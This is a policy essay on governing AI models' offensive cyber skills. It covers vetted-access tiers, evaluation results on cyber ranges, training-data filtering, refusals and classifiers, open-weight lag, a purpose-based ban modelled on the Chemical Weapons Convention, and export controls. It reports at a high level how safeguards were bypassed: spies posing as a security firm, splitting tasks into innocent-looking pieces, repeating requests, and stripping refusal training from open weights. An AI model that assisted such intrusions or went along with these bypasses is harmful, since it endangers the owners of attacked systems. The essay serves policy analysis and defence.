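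| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | Businesses | Further approval for the strongest model, GPT-6 Cyber |

These programmes sort by user, but they also apply the other three tests. Anthropic divides the tiers largely by technique and reserves the highest tier for certain targets. An in-house red team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in every tier. No single test is enough, and the developers seem to have learned this in much the same way as the Wassenaar members did.

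Identity checks would have hindered the spies who, in 2025, got Claude's help by claiming to work for a security firm. They would have had to set up a convincing company, hijack a real one's account or bribe an employee. A state intelligence service can do all of these, so the checks probably exclude petty criminals far better than they exclude governments. They also don't stop a properly verified user who turns to crime, or a police force that spies on journalists.

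Developers therefore monitor what customers do after giving them access. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data, with exemptions for some organisations, and OpenAI has warned that it may restrict customers whose work it can't see. If the customer is a security team, the retained data can include a list of its employer's unrepaired weaknesses. OpenAI angered users in autumn 2026 by telling them it would use Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Its safety lead told Johnson that customers could still keep their work out of training and that the company wanted the data only to prevent abuse.

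### Who decides

OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria. Its current rules leave more to judgement. OpenAI reviews each request, weighs factors such as the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider "cybersecurity ecosystem", and doesn't guarantee access even to paying customers. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days.

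Governments also take part in the choice. In June 2026, while a US order restricted Anthropic's newest models, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI objected to this becoming "the long-term default".

The most common complaint is that trusted access favours large American firms and a few allied governments. Glasswing's 12 named partners were mainly US technology companies and banks. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warned that most governments and central banks could come to depend on American firms for their security. The European Commission spent weeks in the spring asking for Mythos without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. The Stimson Center's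 *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* adds that a country which relies on American models has to consider that Washington could withhold them, and may prefer Chinese ones.

Part of this complaint is out of date. In April, OpenAI was already planning to admit thousands of individuals, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic later offered the Commission access, and by June NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly had access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Individual researchers can now apply for the lowest tier at either company, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days.

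To qualify for the higher tiers, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or a published discovery has to show Anthropic a year of business registration, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. It must also attest to background checks and phishing-resistant logins. These requirements are reasonable for someone who wants help writing exploits, but a bank can meet them more easily than a three-person firm in Nairobi can. The US government also helps to review the top tier, so a team that tests a European or Indian power grid may need US approval to use the best tool.

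In an agreement between rival states, China wouldn't let an American company and the US government decide which Chinese power engineers count as defenders, and the United States wouldn't accept the reverse. Each state could instead vouch for its own testers, but it might then list its military hackers as a security firm. Some of the evidence that Anthropic accepts doesn't depend on any one government, such as full membership in FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Negotiators might start with such bodies, if rival states trusted them to reject unqualified applicants.

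## Limiting a skill that comes with general coding ability

Vetting customers restricts who can use a model's cyberattack skills but leaves those skills in the model. States that don't trust one another's vetting might prefer models that never had the skills. Such models would be hard to build, because a model picks up much of the skill needed for attacks when it learns to program.

### How a coding model learns to attack

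Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text and code, then give it tasks that a computer can mark. In a typical coding task, the model receives a program that fails a test. It reads the code, guesses at the cause, makes a change and runs the program, repeating this until the test passes. Training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to the pass. After many such tasks, the model is better at tracing data through unfamiliar code, spotting assumptions that can fail and working on a problem for hours.

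An attacker needs the same abilities as a programmer fixing bugs, since repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with working out why the program crashes. Making the program run a command instead of crashing takes extra knowledge, but the model can check whether each attempt worked, just as it can check a repair by rerunning a failing test.

In April 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview's cyber skills had emerged as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company did not train the model on security tasks. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the training data. Even if it is true, the model may have learned a lot from the vulnerability reports and hacking tutorials in ordinary web text.

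The Chinese developer Moonshot AI has since tested how much that material matters. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the company's account. Moonshot found that the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities rose steadily as it did more of the later, task-based training. It traced the rise to security-related text in the general training data and to security exercises among the tasks. It removed both from the open-weight version's training and kept the general coding tasks.

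Moonshot then tested both versions on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. Each version received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run arbitrary code with the usual protections switched on. The version trained on the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the version trained without it.

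So most of the skill remained. Either it came from general coding, which would fit Anthropic's explanation, or Moonshot's filter missed a lot of security material. The failure rate in Moonshot's own test doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 54% with the security data and 43% without it, and two more attempts would more than make up the difference. In practice, some tasks are much harder than others, so repetition would help less than this.

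Cyber skill doesn't rise exactly in step with general ability. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared the open-weight model with American ones. GLM-5.2 matched a December 2025 model overall but a February 2026 model on cyber tasks. The earlier Kimi K3 was weak at a specific skill, taking control of the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. TechInformed reports that it failed all 41 tasks of this kind, while the strongest comparison models completed 20 on average.

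Evading defenders may also depend on something besides coding ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of an OpenAI model, found that the model's success rate in vulnerability research and exploitation was 100%, up from 85% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Its evasion score barely changed, rising from 51% to 52%. Limiting evasion might therefore reduce coding ability less than limiting the ability to find flaws, though red teams would lose help with evasion that they need.

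### What the tests found in 2026

UK AISI uses two kinds of test. Narrow tasks measure one skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a website. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which the model has to carry out a whole attack.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step intrusion on a cyber range called "The Last Ones". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do the same. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It started with access to a weakly defended network where nobody was watching for intruders.

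A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts on the first range and three of ten on a second, which no model had completed before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the first range in three of ten attempts. On AISI's expert-level narrow tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Two rival companies reached about the same level in the same month, as one would expect if the skill comes from general progress rather than one company's special training.

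AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It followed many standard defensive practices and left no deliberate way in. As AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December, both of those OpenAI models broke through in every completed run, without human help, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

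| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a customer using the public version should find this much harder. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's testers saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. Still, Zero Energy was much better defended than the ranges from the spring, and OpenAI's newest models defeated it quickly.

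### How fast the skill is growing

To measure growth, AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each narrow task. It then calculates a model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. To compare models fairly, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Because of this limit, the results understate what the newest models can do.

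In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A British government letter of April 2026 reportedly put it at four months. Over a year, the horizon would grow almost threefold at the eight-month rate, sixfold at 4.7 months and eightfold at four.

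Other researchers have found similar rates. AISI used figures from METR, a research non-profit, to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general. This is close to the cyber figure, which is some further evidence that the two skills grow together. Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals, found a doubling time for offensive cyber capability of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

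These estimates are uncertain. AISI's suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and many of the task lengths were expert estimates rather than measured times. Leaving out any single model moved the February estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, and Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks every time, so the suite can no longer measure how much further ahead the newest models are. Doubling the time horizon also doesn't necessarily double the damage a model could do.

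### Weakening the model itself

A developer could start by filtering the training data. Moonshot's result is the best available evidence of how well this works on exploits, and it shows a modest effect. The filtering seems to do little harm to ordinary coding ability, since Moonshot reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro on a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. A comparison of the two Kimi versions on the same test would be better evidence. More aggressive filtering would presumably do more harm, because the developer would eventually have to remove material on ordinary debugging. The London scientists had asked for such filtering only in biology, and Moonshot's figures suggest they had reason to expect less from it in cybersecurity.

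One advantage of filtering training data is that the model still lacks the removed knowledge after its weights are released. Someone who downloads it can't restore that knowledge by changing a setting, but they can train the model further on vulnerability reports, which anyone can collect.

Another approach, called unlearning, is to train the model normally and then try to remove the knowledge. For attack skills, this looks harder than filtering. A developer might erase facts about particular exploits or hacking tools, but an agent can look those up, as the Toronto worm did when it read published advisories. Erasing the ability to work out why a program crashes would ruin the model's ability to program. The removal would also have to withstand further training by anyone who holds the weights.

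A ceiling on computing power would slow the growth of attack skills because it would slow the growth of nearly every skill. It would therefore sacrifice more coding ability than any other limit. The ceiling would also have to cover all stages of training. K3.1 Pro uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so a ceiling on the initial run alone would have missed the improvement in exploitation that Moonshot saw. A model trained under a ceiling stays weaker after its release unless someone trains it further.

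Developers can also limit how much computing power customers can use when running the model. AISI found that Mythos Preview got further through AISI's cyber ranges as the budget rose to 100 million tokens, and expected larger budgets to improve its performance further. A company could refuse such budgets to unverified customers, although customers also need them for large programming jobs. It can't limit a model that runs on someone else's machines. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a 100-million-token run would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models.

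### Controls around a finished model

Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves its coding ability mostly intact, but it also makes the model refuse some legitimate requests from defenders because they look harmful. Refusals have become more reliable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still worked, and a patient attacker can try many times.

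This is why developers combine refusals with misuse classifiers, separate systems that check customers' requests and the model's answers for signs of abuse. Repeated refusals draw the company's attention to a customer, and it can restrict or close the account. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and now gives its safeguards more context from across a user's conversations. The added context addresses the 2025 spies' tactic of splitting an attack into innocent-looking pieces. Classifiers don't reduce the model's coding ability, but they also block some legitimate security work and require the company to read what customers send.

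A developer cannot enforce either control after releasing a model's weights. Users can run the model without the classifier, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes refusal training as often easy to reverse. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by repeating the request a few times. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

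The developer can also decide not to release the model, or to release it only to some people. The model keeps all its abilities, but people without access get neither its coding help nor its attack skills. This works as long as nobody steals the weights and no rival releases an equally capable model. The second condition failed almost at once for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) quotes sceptics who pointed out that it performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so Anthropic's restraint still had some value, but one company alone can't hold back a skill that its competitors are about to reach.

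Commercial pressure also affects what a company does at its own thresholds. While preparing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top cyber level in its framework. It launched the model in November with that rating, which AISI's results supported. In the framework, OpenAI had promised a halt only until it specified adequate safeguards, so the launch doesn't by itself break the promise. But the public now relies on refusals, classifiers and account checks for protection from a model at the highest level.

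### How much time a delay buys

Open-weight models lag behind the best closed models. During that lag, defenders with access to the closed models can find flaws before attackers have an equally capable model that nobody controls. In July 2026, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The newest estimate, from the research group Epoch AI, is six to seven months as of October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It is based on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests, on which the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

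They published this the day before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, so the lag may have shrunk since then. Moonshot says only that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been on sale for at least three months.

If time horizons double every d months, a model L months behind the leader has 2^(−L/d) of the leader's time horizon. With a doubling time of four months and a lag of eight months, that is a quarter. If the leader can handle tasks that take an expert eight hours, the follower can handle two-hour tasks. Eight months later, the follower can handle eight-hour tasks and the leader can handle 32-hour tasks.

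Defenders have only part of the lag to find and fix flaws, because other steps take up the rest. If a company needs one month to vet defenders and give them access, and the owners of vulnerable computers need two months to install the last patches, defenders have three months less than the full lag for this work.

| Open-weight lag | Follower's share of the leader's horizon, doubling every 4 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 8 months | Time to find and fix flaws |
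|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 55% | 71% | 1 month |
| 6.5 months | 32% | 38% | 57% | 3.5 months |
| 8 months | 25% | 31% | 50% | 5 months |

The working time in the last column is very sensitive to the lag. Shortening the lag by 38%, from 6.5 months to four, cuts the working time by more than 70%. If owners need five months to install patches, which is not unusual for hospitals or factories, a lag of 6.5 months leaves about two weeks of working time.

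The developer of the leading model can't extend this period by holding its model back longer. If it delays general release for a year, an open-weight equivalent still arrives after 6.5 months. If it delays for three months, protection during the remaining 3.5 months depends on how well its refusals and monitoring work.

By the same formula, a measure that halves an open-weight model's time horizon delays its arrival at any given level by one doubling time, which is four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one. The same amount of weakening therefore causes a shorter delay when the field moves faster. Moonshot's drop from 90.5% to 81.0% doesn't convert directly into a change in horizon, but it looks much smaller than a halving.

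Even these figures may be optimistic, because a weaker model can work backwards from a patch. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working exploits before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. If defenders with early access to a stronger model find hundreds of flaws and publish the fixes, those fixes also give a weaker model hints about how to exploit the flaws. Early access therefore helps most where updates reach users quickly and the public can't see a fix before then.

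### Whether a skill that can't be removed can be limited

One argument against any agreement rests on a mistaken inference, that nobody can limit attack skills because nobody can remove them from a good coding model. The claim about removal is roughly right, at least for now. Moonshot tried, and its model kept most of the skill. But most existing limits restrict how people use the skill and leave it in the model. GPT-6.2 Astra was able to take over Zero Energy on the day OpenAI put it on sale, and OpenAI controls that ability through filters, account rules and customer checks. The company can improve these the next day if they work badly, or withdraw the model if they fail altogether.

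The conclusion holds for a model whose weights are public, because its ability is then nearly all that can be limited, and the available methods are weak or have serious drawbacks. It also largely holds for a government that has its own model, since outsiders can't set the model's filters or close the government's account. An agreement on access would therefore be most effective against criminals and least effective against the leading cyber powers.

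The date when models of a given strength become downloadable matters most for criminals. Moonshot says it doesn't want its own open-weight releases to advance the limit of cyber capability, and that the skill should spread gradually. States could turn this into a rule that nobody may publish a model's weights until defenders have had access to closed models of equal cyber skill for, say, eight months. Developers could still publish open-weight models, and ordinary programmers would get them some months later.

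Such a rule would hold the lag constant but would not cap the level of danger. With time horizons doubling every four months, the time horizon of the strongest downloadable model would still grow eightfold each year. Defenders would get their eight months for each new generation, but the next one might arrive before they had finished repairing the vulnerabilities the last one found.

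## Banning by purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does

Nobody can yet remove attack skills from a good coding model, but states could ban people from building or keeping AI cyber agents for hostile purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, treats toxic chemicals this way. Its drafters banned possessing them for use as weapons, but not the chemicals themselves, because many are also used to purify water or make plastics. Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) counts 193 member states in the CWC.

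### How the definition works

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. Article II(1)(a) counts toxic chemicals, and the ingredients for making them, as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

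Prohibition is therefore the default, as Arms Control Law's *What is a chemical weapon?* (2018) points out. Anyone who has a toxic chemical must fit one of the four exceptions in Article II(9):

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks;
- military purposes that don't use poisoning as a method of warfare, such as fuelling a rocket with a toxic propellant;
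- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

*New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* notes that chlorine isn't on any of the treaty's lists. A waterworks may keep it to disinfect drinking water, but chlorine that an army keeps to release over a town is a chemical weapon even before it is used.

The test of types and quantities lets inspectors check a stated purpose against physical facts. If a laboratory said it was testing gas masks but held tonnes of nerve agent instead of grams, the quantity alone would give inspectors reason to doubt the explanation.

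### Why the drafters didn't rely on a list

The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes how an expert subcommittee at the Washington Naval Conference reported in January 1922 that governments could neither prohibit research into new gases nor restrict the manufacture of gases with growing peacetime uses. The subcommittee thought the only practicable limit was a ban on gas attacks against cities and other large groups of civilians. The delegates overruled it and agreed to a treaty banning all use of poison gas in war. The treaty failed, but it led to the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Diplomats first set out the general-purpose criterion in full during the disarmament talks of 1932–34, and later used it in the biological weapons treaty of 1972 and the chemical weapons treaty of 1993.

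The subcommittee's reasons closely resemble today's objections to limiting AI's offensive cyber capabilities. The subcommittee was right that nobody could stop factories from making chlorine, but a ban on chemical weapons did not require that. Still, states took about seventy years after that report to agree on the CWC.

*Memorandum submitted by Professor J P Perry Robinson, University of Sussex* gives two reasons why the negotiators preferred to ban purposes rather than a list of chemicals. Many chemicals had peaceful uses that a ban on the substances would have harmed, and scientists would eventually invent weapons that weren't on the list. The second reason probably matters more for AI, where a list could be out of date before states had ratified it.

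The poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England in March 2018 shows how the purpose criterion covers unlisted chemicals. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed by Soviet chemists, and wasn't on the treaty's lists. It still counted as a chemical weapon because assassination is not a permitted purpose. States added Novichok agents to the lists in 2019.

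The lists, called schedules, mainly guide inspections. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, while Schedule 3 includes chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. Members declare their relevant stocks and factories, and OPCW inspectors visit regularly to check the declarations, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains. A member may also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member state, but none had done so by 2018.

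The inspectors' routine work covers far less than the ban does. When Perry Robinson wrote in 2000, the schedules contained 29 chemicals and 14 families of chemicals. For every other poison, each government had to enforce the criterion at home. He criticised even Britain's efforts, which he thought no other country matched.

### A clause for AI cyber agents

A similar clause for AI could read:

> No state may develop, acquire, keep, transfer or use an AI cyber agent, or let anyone under its jurisdiction do so, except for a permitted purpose, and only if the agent's targets, permissions and scale of operation are consistent with that purpose. The permitted purposes are (a) research, industry and other peaceful activity; (b) protecting computer systems, including by testing them with their owners' consent; (c) military activity that does not involve entering or disrupting computers without their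 owners' consent; and (d) law enforcement.

Under a ban by purpose, a company that trains a model to write and repair software could sell it no matter how well the model can break into networks, because the company's purpose is peaceful. A customer who builds the model into a system for stealing secrets would have a prohibited agent. The framework that Chinese spies built around Claude in 2025 would therefore have been illegal before their first break-in, but Anthropic would not have been in breach.

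The clause is lenient towards developers, though. It wouldn't cover a company that publishes a model's weights for programmers to use, even if the company knows that criminals will download them too. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that governments should regulate AI by its intended use and "foreseeable effects". Adding foreseeable effects to the clause would cover that company, but criminal use of any strong coding model is foreseeable, so the clause could turn back into a limit on capability. Neither this clause nor a ban on use would cover accidents such as the Medicare intrusion, which would need a separate rule.

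A penetration-testing firm qualifies under (b) as long as its clients consent. If investigators found its agent loaded with the addresses of hospitals that had never hired the firm, those targets would be inconsistent with its stated purpose.

Suppose a military cyber unit runs an AI agent against a replica of its own country's power grid to find weaknesses, which counts as protection. If a neighbouring country uses the same equipment, the unit could run an identical exercise to rehearse an attack on that country, which the clause would prohibit. The unit's computers might contain no evidence of which purpose the exercise served. If a unit openly has an offensive mission, the clause would take away its AI agents. Drafters could soften (c) to allow any operation that complies with international law, but governments generally maintain that their own operations comply, so the clause would then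 restrain them very little.

A purpose-based ban would make a criminal group's fine-tuned model illegal as soon as the group trained it for theft, and the state where the group lives would have to act. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention already requires states to criminalise making or possessing programs designed mainly for computer crime, if the person intends to use them for it. It exempts authorised testing and lets states opt out of parts of the rule. Many countries therefore already have a purpose-based ban on hacking tools for private individuals, and the new clause would extend it to governments.

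### The law-enforcement exception

Members of the CWC have argued for decades about its exceptions, most of all about police weapons. Under Article I(5), as quoted in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *CWC*, each state "undertakes not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare". An army therefore may not fire tear gas at enemy soldiers, although police may fire it at a crowd.

The general-purpose criterion seems to apply to riot control agents, since the Convention's definition of a toxic chemical includes chemicals that cause temporary incapacitation. Some people doubted that it applied, but Chayes, Meselson and Smith argued in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents* that the text settles the question, because every riot control agent is also a toxic chemical.

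But the convention's text doesn't specify which other chemicals police may use, or whether soldiers abroad can count as enforcing the law. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an opioid gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage-taking, killing more than a hundred hostages. It took until 2021 for the treaty's members to decide, in a vote Russia opposed, that law enforcement does not cover spraying such chemicals.

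The law enforcement exception in the draft AI clause would cause more trouble. Police break into suspects' phones and criminals' servers, often in other countries. A government that treats its exiled critics as criminals could call hacking their phones law enforcement. A government could also keep an attack unit by transferring it to the interior ministry. Drafters could limit such abuse by requiring a court order and restricting the exception to a state's own territory, but investigators often don't know where a server is until they are inside it.

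### What could stand in for quantity

Quantity is good evidence of purpose when legitimate users need very little of something. The CWC's definition of a weapons production facility excludes plants that can make less than one tonne a year of the chemicals concerned. A large stock of chlorine is much weaker evidence on its own, because industry produces enormous amounts of it.

AI cyber agents resemble chlorine more than nerve agent, because the same model weights can serve a bank's security testers or a thief. Extra copies of the weights cost almost nothing, and running them is cheap. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run with DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $1.19, so 10,000 such runs would cost about $12,000, too little for any foreign government to notice. Defenders may even do more of the suspicious-looking work than attackers do. OpenAI, for example, wrote hundreds of Linux exploits to get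 the flaws repaired.

Other evidence might work better. Reinhold and Reuter (2021) propose classifying malicious software as a weapon by functional features that an examiner can measure before anyone uses it. The table lists this proposal with other possible substitutes.

| Evidence | What would suggest a prohibited purpose | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Target data | Network maps and stolen passwords from an organisation that hasn't agreed to a test | A security team is studying what criminals stole |
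| Missing authorisation | No owner's consent or court order for the machines the agent enters | The agent left its test environment by accident |
| Scale of use | Simultaneous break-in attempts on thousands of unrelated networks | A testing company has many clients |
| Unreported flaws | A store of exploits that nobody has disclosed to the software's makers | The makers are slow to respond |
| Functions | Software that destroys files or hides from the computer's owner | A red team is imitating a real attack |

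Target data is probably the best of these before an attack, because defenders seldom need another organisation's passwords. But an agent can collect this data after launch, so there may be nothing to find beforehand. If the data does exist beforehand, a military unit would keep it among its most secret files. A purpose-based ban on AI agents would therefore probably work much like a ban on their use, with most of the evidence appearing after an attack. Chlorine presents a similar problem. The OPCW investigated its suspected use in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018 only after the attack.

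Inferring purpose from indirect evidence can also lead to serious mistakes. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons production. He also notes that restrictions on breweries were considered in earlier efforts to control biological weapons, because brewing equipment can also produce such weapons.

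### Proposals to copy the convention

People had suggested copying the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) for cyber weapons well before AI agents existed. The article *Cyber Weapons Convention* (2010) called the CWC a "useful model" and noted that 98% of governments had ratified it. According to Just Security, Russia proposed a treaty in 2012, modelled on the CWC, that would ban states from secretly planting malicious code to be activated in a war. Microsoft's *A Digital Geneva Convention to protect cyberspace* cites the CWC as a precedent for managing dangerous weapons.

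Many of these proposals draw more on the convention's institutions than on its definition of a chemical weapon. The Just Security article recommends an international organisation that would monitor attacks across borders, help victims and work out who was responsible. It concedes that the United States and Russia had both violated key provisions of the convention. For AI, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the convention's supply controls and inspections as a model for governing computing power. *The LLM Mirage* is closer to the general-purpose criterion, but it starts from the legal reviews that states must carry out before they use a new weapon.

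Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. In his accompanying statement, he calls preventing serious harm from AI a "vital common interest" but doesn't mention the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model, so his signature isn't evidence that he favours that approach. The organisers do cite the convention as proof that states can cooperate, because its members have destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

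An article from the Hoover Institution objects that states could clearly identify and ban chemical agents, whereas AI is a collection of dual-use technologies. Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach* reports a similar argument, that dual use makes it virtually impossible to ban cyber tools themselves. These objections work well against a list of forbidden tools but are much weaker against a ban on purposes. Drafters invented the general-purpose criterion because they couldn't simply ban dual-use chemicals like chlorine.

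### Where chemical and cyber weapons differ

Brown and Friedman, in *A Cyber Warfare Convention?*, make a stronger case against the analogy, although they misdescribe the CWC as based on "a clearly defined list of banned substances". They argue that states gave up chemical and biological weapons largely because they saw little use for them. Wind and sunlight made the effects unpredictable, safe storage was expensive, and nuclear powers had a stronger deterrent. Cyber weapons, by contrast, were already very effective when Brown and Friedman wrote more than a decade ago, and AI has since made attacks cheaper.

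The most serious obstacle to the draft clause is probably that states claim a right to conduct cyber operations and have strong reasons to keep it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had renounced a whole class of weapon, so they could agree that no military purpose justified poisoning people. States could instead allow AI cyber agents except for a few named purposes, such as disabling hospitals or interfering with nuclear command systems. More governments might accept that, but the agreement would lose one of the main advantages of the purpose criterion, which is that it covers hostile purposes nobody thought to list.

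Brown and Friedman also point to the moral revulsion that helped outlaw poison gas. Cyberattacks rarely produce the pictures of dying civilians that might provoke similar revulsion. Malicious software is also harder to detect, since it can go unnoticed for years, whereas chemical agents stand out from their surroundings.

Inspection is also harder for cyber weapons than for chemical weapons. The owner of a chemical plant can declare its tanks and pipes. Brown and Friedman argue that an offensive cyber centre would look much like a software company, and that even on a surprise visit inspectors could not tell it from a defensive command post. AI weakens this argument a little, because training the strongest models takes large data centres, which governments could ask developers to declare. But an attacker can run a downloaded model almost anywhere, and inspectors could not learn what the attacker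 intends from a declaration of the data centre that trained it.

Brown and Friedman concede that states can sign a treaty without effective verification, as they did with the biological weapons treaty. But Wasil and colleagues note that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while bound by that treaty, until defectors exposed the programme.

Cryptography may be a closer precedent than chemistry. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) notes that AI and cryptography both consist of algorithms, run on general-purpose hardware, have a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. For decades, governments controlled cryptography mainly by requiring licences to export it.

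## Export controls on model weights and model access

The United States has tried to control AI models as governments once controlled cryptography. An export control usually leaves a product legal at home and requires a licence before anyone sends it abroad. Officials can refuse the licence without proving what the foreign customer intends, whereas a ban based on purpose would require that proof. A country can impose export controls without a treaty, but it can't stop foreign companies from selling or publishing similar products.

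### What counts as an export

American rules on dual-use exports cover goods, software and "technology", which includes know-how. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gives each type of controlled item a classification number. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the customer and the intended use. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company for particular transactions by sending it a private letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such "is informed" letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, and public restrictions often follow.

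When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States, US law treats the release as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. For example, an American laboratory that gives a controlled design to an Indian engineer in Seattle has exported it to India, unless she is a permanent resident of the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether using an AI model can be a deemed export.

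Model weights fit this law fairly well. They are stored in files, so sending them to Singapore is an export, and letting a foreign employee copy them is probably a deemed export. Remote access fits less well, because the weights stay on the developer's servers in the United States while a customer in Singapore uses the model. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

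Export controls that cover only model weights do not stop attackers from misusing a hosted model. The spies who used Claude in 2025, for example, never had its weights.

### The 2025 control on weights

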